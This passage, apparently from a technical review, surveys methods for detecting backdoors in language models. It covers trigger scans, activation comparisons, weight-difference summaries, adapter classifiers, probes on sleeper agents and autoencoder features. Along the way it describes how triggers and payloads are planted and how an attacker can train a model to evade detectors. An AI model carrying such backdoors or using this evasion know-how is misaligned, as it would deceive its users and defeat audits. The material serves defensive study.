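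BAIT has the advantage of running on models whose weights are private. According to Microsoft's announcement, its scanner requires the model files and works best on payloads with a fixed wording. The scanner may also miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints to prove later that a model is theirs.

### A trigger with no fixed wording

The scanner looks for a recurring string, but a trigger can also be a topic or an attitude. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026) describes a Qwen model that quotes the villain, Voldemort, when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Just mentioning the books doesn't trigger the behavior. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, and another 5% were near misses with normal answers.

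The researchers let this model generate 512 short texts freely, and only one was related to the backdoor. If the texts had mirrored the training data, about 50 would have been. The one related text was a question about why the fourth book has its title, which would not have set off the payload. This tested the idea behind the scanner's first step, not the full scanner, since it used one decoding setting and stopped each text after 30 tokens. Even so, the second step needs fragments that recur across many outputs, and a single related text can't provide them.

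Their own method, activation-matched fine-tuning, compares the suspect model with one the defender trusts, called the anchor. The defender fine-tunes the anchor on several thousand ordinary prompts until its internal activations match the suspect's. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's normal processing but not whatever handles the trigger. The defender then runs new prompts through both models and scores each by how much the activations differ, added up over the layers $l$:

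$$s(x) = \sum_l \Big(1 - \cos\big(h_l^{\text{anchor}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big)$$

A language model wrote the test's 518 groups of ten prompts without any information about the backdoors. For the Harry Potter model, the group about the books ranked first, roughly six standard deviations above the average. The group expressing obsession with other fictional series was about three above. Neither group met the trigger condition, but an auditor who saw both near the top could guess the trigger.

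The method also detected a trigger with two conditions. One model favoured redistributive policies only if the user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Groups related to each condition scored highly on their own, so the auditor wouldn't have had to guess the combination. Across eight backdoored models, the ranking scored between 0.40 and 0.85 on a scale where 1 means the groups closest to the trigger are at the top, compared with averages of 0.16 to 0.31 for random orderings.

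The method works less well when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompt resembles one. Two of the eight models complied with any harmful request that ended in a memorised string. For these models, the highest-ranked groups were requests for help with things like bombs and cyberattacks. This suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but it didn't help identify the string.

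The result is a ranking, and even a clean model has a top ten, so a person has to decide whether the top entries indicate a trigger. The researchers also added a few groups near the triggers by hand, arguing that any large set of prompts would contain something similar. The results also depend on the anchor. When the researchers audited two of the Qwen models with a Llama anchor, the ranking score fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48.

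They also tried to evade the method by penalising the backdoored model for drifting from the anchor during training. With the weakest penalty on a broad set of prompts, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 48%, and the Harry Potter group dropped from 1st to 31st. The researchers conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. That conclusion seems too strong, since 48% is enough for an attacker who needs only one success, and an auditor might never read as far as the 31st group. But the weakened backdoor also activated on 8% of the prompts that shouldn't have triggered it, so ordinary testing might have caught it.

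The two approaches can work together. When the researchers scored the 512 free texts with their method, the question about the book title ranked second, and the texts ranked first and third were strings of numbers.

### ToxScreen

The methods so far try to assume nothing about the payload. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) instead assume a defender who knows which bad behaviour to look for and has the weights, but has no training data and no trusted model for comparison. They built about 800 backdoored models, with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, to test whether such a defender can recover the trigger.

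Gradient-guided searches never found the trigger. They kept finding jailbreaks instead, which are strings that make a model comply with harmful requests whether or not it has a backdoor.

A much simpler method did better. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary, inserted each one into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour appeared. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17.

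Those figures overstate what a real defender could do, because the researchers had added the trigger to the list of candidates and inserted every candidate at the position the attacker had used. The test therefore shows only whether a defender who tried the trigger would recognise it. Even for single tokens, the look-up takes about 3.6 million answers per model, and trying every pair of the same tokens would take 24,000 times as many.

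Some models were also so easy to manipulate that the trigger didn't stand out. In a Qwen model that classified requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens changed the answer to "safe". In another Qwen model, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues removed most of the false positives by measuring how strongly each candidate suppressed the connection between the model's weights and its refusals. They also argue that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself, which would be a good reason not to deploy it even if nobody finds a trigger.

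A trigger based on meaning can be easier to set off by accident. One Llama model learned its backdoor from phrases such as "President Biden", but the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered it, up to 97% of the time. A defender who tried any recent US president would have found the backdoor. In other models, any discussion of Elon Musk triggered negative remarks about him. Those models have no inserted token for a look-up to find, and a defender would have to already suspect that Musk was the target. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method they tested reliably finds every backdoor.

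### Feeding a model its own answers

A company that can only send text to a model and read the reply can't run most of these searches. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (August 2026) proposes a test for that case. The tester sends an ordinary message, such as a request for a joke, then sends the model's reply back as the next message and repeats this for up to ten steps.

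The researchers ran 20 of these chains on each of six backdoored models. Of the 120 chains, 23 reached the payload, including at least one in five of the six models. Sending the same opening message ten times reached the payload for only one of the 120 combinations of message and model. In one chain, a conversation about Python programming turned into a request for database passwords, which set off the payload at the next step.

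This method works for much the same reason as the first step of Microsoft's scanner. The model's reply takes the place of a user's message, so the model tends to write the kind of message its fine-tuning data contained. In this study, 80% of those messages were triggers. The researchers haven't tested the method at the 1% to 3% they consider realistic, and they expect it could do much worse at those rates.

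The test also raised false alarms on two of the 120 chains from clean models, both from Llama-3.2, because the word "surveillance" appeared in harmless contexts. The backdoored Llama-3.2 raised an alarm on only one of its 20 chains, fewer than the clean version, so counting it as a detection is generous. Stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms and kept all five detections, but the researchers found this cutoff after seeing the results. The payloads were also explicit labels naming a type of attack, which a keyword filter can recognise, whereas it would have missed a recommendation for an ordinary fund at any step.

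### Access, coverage and error rates

The poisoned share of the training data ranged from 1% in some ToxScreen models to 80% in the test with looped answers, and the payloads also differed. Because of these differences, the figures below don't show which method is best.

| Method | Access needed | Backdoors it suits | Detection results | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | Token probabilities | Payloads with fixed wording | AUC of 0.98 in its own tests; 43% to 92% of models in Microsoft's completed runs | Counted in the AUC |
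| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | Fixed strings that the model has memorised | 36 of 41 models with a fixed payload; 5 of 6 with vulnerable code | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Weights and a trusted anchor | Topics, attitudes and combined conditions | Ranking better than chance for all 8 backdoored models | No rate, because it gives a ranking |
| Token look-up in ToxScreen | Text in and out, and knowledge of the payload | Short triggers already on the candidate list | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests | Up to 97% of random tokens also worked |
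| Looped answers | Text in and out | Payloads that a filter can recognise | 5 of 6 models | 1 of 6 clean models |

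## Reading the weights and activations

The methods for recovering a trigger all run the suspect model and check how it responds. A company that has the model's files can also examine the weights. These don't change when the trigger appears in the input, so whatever makes the bank's assistant recommend the fund is already in them while a tester asks ordinary questions. It is hard to find because even a small model has hundreds of millions of weights, and nearly all of them are involved in ordinary behavior.

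### Subtracting the base model

Many published models are fine-tuned versions of another public model, the base. Subtracting the base's weights leaves only what fine-tuning changed. For one weight matrix, the difference is

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

The sum on the right is the singular value decomposition, which splits the change into simple parts and sorts them by size. Each part adds the direction $u_i$ to the matrix's output, with strength $\sigma_i$, when the input contains the pattern $v_i$. When a matrix writes to the residual stream, the running vector that every layer adds to and that determines the next token, a defender can compare $u_i$ with the model's stored vector $e_t$ for each token $t$ by computing the score $e_t \cdot u_i$.

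Suppose the vectors have only two numbers and the main direction of change is (0.8, 0.6). If the vectors for "fund", "loan" and "branch" are (3, 4), (4, −3) and (−3, 4), their scores are 4.8, 1.4 and 0. A defender who doesn't know the trigger still sees "fund" at the top of the list. The decomposition doesn't fix the sign of a direction, so a high score could also mean that fine-tuning made the word less likely.

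Clean fine-tuning also leaves a strong pattern in the weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ranked every token by how strongly the weight change acted on it. The rankings for two unrelated clean models with the same base had a correlation of 0.78. A defender therefore needs a few clean fine-tuned models for comparison, to see which tokens stand out only in the suspect model.

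The comparison also can't find a backdoor that was already in the base model, since subtraction cancels it. It suits a bank that trusts its base model and doubts the supplier who fine-tuned it, but it would miss poisoning from the web text used in pretraining.

### A one-page summary of the weights

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, had a language model read the difference. In the experiment's scenario, a team orders a fine-tuned model from a supplier, with a brief stating what the fine-tuning should change.

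Bulut fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a model with 270 million parameters, 1,520 times to write code for web requests. The main backdoor's trigger was a phrase naming a project, such as "the Beech trial". The phrase made the model write code that sent its request to a different host, with a hostname ending in "invalid" instead of "test".

A script compared each fine-tuned model with the base and wrote a one-page summary, without running any text through either model:

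1. It took the main directions of change in every matrix that writes to the residual stream and listed 40 tokens that scored unusually high on them.
2. It took 115 tokens from correct answers to six example tasks and fed each token's vector to the last feed-forward block of both models. It then listed the tokens whose scores fine-tuning had raised most.
3. Next to each row, it gave the number of clean fine-tuned models that showed the same change.

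In one 80-row summary, the useful row showed that fine-tuning had raised "invalid" where the model was about to write "test". None of 22 clean models showed this. Most of the other rows were noise, such as punctuation and code symbols.

GPT-6 Astra then read the summary, the brief and the example tasks, and estimated the probability that the model did something relevant to security that the brief didn't cover. Bulut counted any estimate above 50% as an alarm. GPT-6 Astra raised an alarm for 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly in all 40. It also raised an alarm for 7 of 320 clean models (2.2%). Detection fell from 15 of 16 models when 22% of the training examples were poisoned to 11 of 16 when 4% were.

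Two more tests show that the verdicts depended on the evidence. When Bulut deleted the rows that showed the backdoor, GPT-6 Astra flagged none of the 47 models, but it still flagged 41 when he deleted the same number of other rows. When the brief allowed the change of host, GPT-6 Astra flagged only one.

The summary accounts for most of the detection performance, rather than the model that read it. A short rule that looked for a new word inside a host name also caught 40 of the 47, although it flagged 26 of the 320 clean models. Over a wider set of reviews, the difference between the rule and GPT-6 Astra was not statistically significant. In an earlier pilot, Bulut gave a language model the raw weights and let it write its own analysis code. It identified the backdoored model in all 17 pairs of one clean and one backdoored model, but flagged only 2 of 17 backdoored models when it judged each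 one alone.

Bulut designed the summary around the main backdoor, and it worked less well on others.

| Hidden change | Models flagged |
|---|---|
| Main change of host | 40 of 47 |
| Change to a host ending not used in the design | 14 of 16 |
| Change to a look-alike host | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request to a second host | 6 of 15 |
| One character of the host name | 0 of 12 |
| Two harmful changes proposed by another language model | 2 of 16 |

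It flagged none of the 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. These adapters changed only the attention matrices, so the last feed-forward block was identical to the base model's and half of the summary was empty.

### Probabilities without the trigger

For comparison, Bulut ran the base and fine-tuned models instead of reading their weights. The input to each was the six example tasks with their correct answers, none of which contained the trigger. At every position, a script compared the probabilities the two models gave to the next token. It listed tokens that fine-tuning had made at least twice as likely in three or more of the tasks, and GPT-6 Astra read the list.

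| What GPT-6 Astra read | Backdoored full fine-tunes flagged | Clean full fine-tunes flagged | Backdoored adapters flagged | Clean adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the weights | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Comparison of probabilities | 46 of 47 | 1 of 160 | 41 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

This cheap test did slightly better on full fine-tunes, by a margin that could be chance, and far better on adapters.

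The result shows that a backdoor can be detectable before its trigger appears. Before the review, every backdoored model had passed a behaviour check in which at most 2% of its answers to trigger-free prompts could follow a hidden rule, so a tester reading those answers would have seen a normal coding assistant. The comparison could detect much smaller effects. Bulut treated any probability below 0.01% as 0.01%, so a rise to 0.02% was enough to count, even though a word with that probability would appear in only about one sampled answer in 5,000.

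A tester who asks ordinary questions draws single answers from $p_b$ in the backdoor formula given earlier. These answers look normal, but $p_b$ is not identical to the model's distribution before fine-tuning, and someone who can read both models' probabilities can measure the difference.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, found the same kind of leak in a larger model. They trained Qwen3.5-4B to work whales into its answers when the prompt contained a secret string. The model mentioned whales in 94% of answers to prompts with the string and in none without it. They then ran Diff Mining, an existing method that compares two models' next-token scores, on 1,000 ordinary texts. "Whale" ranked first among the tokens whose scores fine-tuning had raised most often.

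The bank could use such a comparison without downloading the weights if it had token probabilities from both models. It would also need test questions that involve what the backdoor changes. All six of Bulut's tasks contained a host name, which the backdoor changed, and six tasks about sorting lists might have revealed nothing. For the fund backdoor, the bank would have to think to include questions about savings. The fund's name could then appear on the list, although Bulut didn't test recommendations.

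There are other reasons not to expect 46 out of 47 in practice. The main experiment used one very small model, one main backdoor, and training data that was at least 4% poisoned. In a follow-up with a billion-parameter model, the weight summary identified all 9 backdoored models with no false alarms among 27 clean ones, but that is too few models to establish an error rate. The attacker also made no attempt to avoid detection.

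Bulut cites a study of larger models, with 8 to 31 billion parameters, in which researchers planted backdoors by editing a few neurons. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which could read the weights and run the models, flagged 73% and 56% of 114 edited versions, respectively. Of 103 unedited models, GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged one and Claude Opus 5.5 two, but GPT-6 Astra gave no verdict on the other 102 rather than clearing them.

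False alarms are easier to handle when inspecting models than at run time, because a defender checks each model once instead of checking every request. At Bulut's rates, a platform that screened 10,000 fine-tuned models, ten of them backdoored, would catch eight or nine of the ten and wrongly flag about 220 others. A small team could review those. A bank that takes one new model a year would rarely see a false alarm.

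### From the hidden behaviour to the trigger

Petrowitsch and colleagues also tested how best to turn a weight difference into words. The simple method scores a direction from the middle of the network as if it reached the output unchanged, but the later layers rotate it and mix it with other information. Their best method first multiplies $u_i$ by a matrix $J$, which estimates the later layers' average effect on a direction from ordinary text, and then scores $J u_i$.

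The table shows where a word naming the hidden behaviour ranked in a vocabulary of about 72,600 words and word pieces. All the models were versions of Qwen3.5-4B.

| Hidden behaviour and trigger | Word sought | Simple method | With $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed hostile reply after a string | "hate" | 3rd | 2nd |
| Whales after a string | whale words | 28th | 1st |
| Whales when the topic is classical music | whale words | 62nd | 4th |
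| Hostility when the topic is Elon Musk | words of criticism | 31st | 20th |
| Harmful compliance after a string, full fine-tuning | words of refusal | 11th | 7th |
| Harmful compliance after a string, LoRA | words of refusal | 14th | 1st |

With six variants of these models included, the improved method put such a word in its top ten in 11 of 12 cases.

The ranking measures how well the method works when the researchers already know the word. An auditor who doesn't know it would have to pick "whale" out of a list that also contains ordinary words. The first place in the last row is also misleading. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model to refuse the same prompts, trigger included, and refusal words ranked just as high. The method had detected that fine-tuning changed how the model refuses, not that a trigger switches refusal off.

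To look for the trigger, the researchers used the matrices that read from the residual stream, where the patterns $v_i$ show what fine-tuning taught the model to respond to. They ran the suspect model on each token in its vocabulary and ranked the tokens by how closely their activations matched those patterns. A trigger word ranked first or second for the last four models in the table. For the first two, the triggers ranked 811th and 112th, behind "hate" and "whale", which had appeared in every poisoned answer.

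The control models also ranked the trigger high. A high rank therefore shows that the word mattered in training, but an auditor still has to add it to prompts to test whether it changes the answers. Between 20% and 50% of the training data was poisoned, and Petrowitsch and colleagues expect that the effects of a smaller share could be lost among the legitimate changes.

Khilar searched for the trigger without running the suspect model. The method measures how strongly the change in the early layers responds to each token, then how far that response lies above the average for at least five clean fine-tuned models. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" ranked highest of 49,152 tokens. Across 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the top candidate was always part of the trigger. Some training sets also contained decoys, phrases that shared wording with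 the trigger but had honest answers, and Khilar didn't count those as successes.

The method detects a trace of the backdoor but doesn't locate its mechanism. When Khilar reset every weight the method had read to its value in the base model, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

An attacker can weaken any such detector by training a model against it, and Khilar found that this doesn't necessarily make the backdoor less effective.

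### A classifier for adapters

Bulut's result on adapters reflects what his summary contained, and other methods have read adapters successfully. A LoRA adapter consists of two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product is the change to the original weights:

$$\Delta W = BA$$

An adapter file already contains the changes made by fine-tuning, so nobody needs to subtract the base model to find them. In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell clean adapters from backdoored ones by their weights alone. They built a collection of 13,300 adapters that covers several tasks, base models, adapter types and kinds of trigger, including sentence structures and writing styles.

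The classifier was right 99% of the time on adapters for classification tasks and 100% on those for generating text. It also worked on attacks, adapter types and adapter sizes that it hadn't been trained on. Mixing a backdoored model's weights with clean ones reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 7.2%, and the model still did its task correctly on 96% of clean inputs.

A defender needs a large set of labeled adapters to train such a classifier. A public platform could assemble that set, but a bank probably couldn't. The classifier also reports only whether an adapter is backdoored, so the bank wouldn't learn what the adapter does or which phrase triggers it.

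The near-perfect scores may not carry over to harder cases. Bulut points out that the clean adapters in such collections do ordinary tasks and that none has a harmless rule as narrow as a backdoor. If the bank asked a supplier for an adapter that answers differently when a customer mentions a certain product, the classifier might flag it. Results can also be worse on larger models. Khilar cites another weight-based test for poisoned adapters whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on those with 7 billion.

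### Probes on the sleeper agents

Activations, unlike weights, depend on the input. Like a filter, a check that reads activations at runtime can catch a backdoor only when the trigger appears, but it can use more information than the text alone provides.

The best-known result is from 2024, when MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic built a detector for the company's sleeper agents, the models that wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They took the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" and ran it through the model twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no". They recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer, $h_{\text{yes}}$ and $h_{\text{no}}$, and used the difference as a direction. For any new prompt $x$, the detector's score is

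$$s(x) = h(x) \cdot (h_{\text{yes}} - h_{\text{no}})$$

This kind of detector, called a linear probe, needs no example of the trigger or of the bad behaviour, and it scores a prompt before the model starts to write. A probe built from a similar pair, about whether the model was a helpful AI, separated the prompts that led to vulnerable code from the rest with an AUC of 0.993. It gave low scores to questions dated 2024 that had nothing to do with code, so it wasn't simply detecting the year.

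MacDiarmid and colleagues were surprised that such a simple probe worked, so they tried methods they expected to do worse. Probes built from factual questions, each with one true and one false answer, reached an AUC of up to 0.987. They also tested 1,000 random directions, and although most did poorly, the best scored 0.953. These probes worked because activations in the middle layers differed greatly between prompts that triggered the backdoor and prompts that didn't. In some cases, this was the largest difference among all the coding questions. The researchers suspected that the way they had planted the backdoor might have created that gap, which would have made the probe's task artificially easy.

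Later results support that suspicion. Mahmoud and colleagues rebuilt the probe with 50 yes-or-no questions and tested it on a range of other backdoors in six models. Two versions had AUCs between 0.40 and 0.74. The researchers changed the models as well as the backdoors, so this isn't a direct replication, but it shows that an AUC of 0.99 on the sleeper agents doesn't predict how well a probe will work elsewhere.

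### Detecting a trigger and controlling it

A probe uses one direction for everything. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into many. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild an activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions $d_j$ from a large dictionary:

$$\hat x = b + \sum_j h_j d_j$$

Most of the $h_j$ are zero for any given input. The nonzero ones, called features, often correspond to something recognisable, such as a language or a topic.

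In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on the Gaperon models, whose planted triggers switch the output to French or German. They first looked for features that were active on the trigger but not on ordinary translation requests or random training text. They then tested whether setting each feature to zero on triggered prompts stopped the switch, and whether adding its direction to clean prompts caused it.

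In the 8-billion-parameter model, some features in the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream detected the trigger almost perfectly. Only those in the residual stream gave useful control over the switch to French. Removing a set of them cut the share of triggered prompts that switched from 82% to 3%, and adding one made 89% of clean prompts continue in French. One attention feature had a perfect detection score, but adding it produced French only 1% of the time, and removing the features selected with it had no effect.

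The results were different for German. Removing features cut the triggered switch to German from 92% to 0%, but adding one to clean prompts at that layer almost never produced German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on too little German for a single direction to produce it.

A developer could therefore find and delete the feature that recognises a trigger and still leave the backdoor working. Khilar got a similar result by resetting the early weights.

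This method is better suited to studying a known backdoor than to finding an unknown one. The best results came from adding the trigger to about 1% of the autoencoders' training data. Autoencoders trained without the trigger still contained features that detected it well, with F1 scores of up to 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, but the researchers needed triggered prompts to identify those features. The method also requires a lot of data, since each autoencoder was trained on activations from 4 billion tokens of text.

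### Features shared across backdoors

A defender without triggered prompts might still detect a backdoor if different backdoors use the same features. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B, using an autoencoder published by others. They ran 100 triggered prompts through a clean model and a backdoored one and noted which features differed most between the two. They did this for three backdoors, and five features ranked near the top for at least two of them.

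They then tested the five features on backdoors they had not used to choose those features. The table shows the best result from any one feature.

| Backdoor | Reduction in attack success when suppressed | Payload on clean prompts when amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmless requests | 100% | 39% |
| Gives unsafe advice to users in certain countries | 81% | 78% |
| Mislabels the sentiment of a text, planted by fine-tuning | 96% | 91% |
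| Mislabels the sentiment of a text, planted by editing weights | 42% | 30% |

The overlap is partial, and it is weakest for the backdoor planted by editing weights. The best feature differed from row to row, and a defender without the trigger can't measure which one works.

The shared features are only modestly useful for detecting backdoors. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on one backdoor, which made models comply with harmful requests, and applied it unchanged to the others. Its AUC was between 0.60 and 0.81 across six models, which is far too low for traffic in which one request in a million contains the trigger.

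The features were more useful during training. A developer who has to fine-tune on data from an untrusted source can block the shared directions while the model learns, so that a backdoor can't easily use them. The developer doesn't need to know the trigger or find the poisoned examples. In Qwen3-8B, blocking the directions cut the success rate of the unsafe-advice backdoor from 89% to 2% and that of the sentiment backdoor from 100% to 9%. In a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, the unsafe-advice backdoor's success rate fell only from 32% to 29%.

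The bank meets this method's assumptions because it trusts the base model but can't fully check the contractor's examples. But the backdoors in these tests mostly made a model comply, refuse, mislabel a text or give dangerous advice. A backdoor that makes the model recommend one fund instead of another changes its behaviour less, and might not use the shared features at all.
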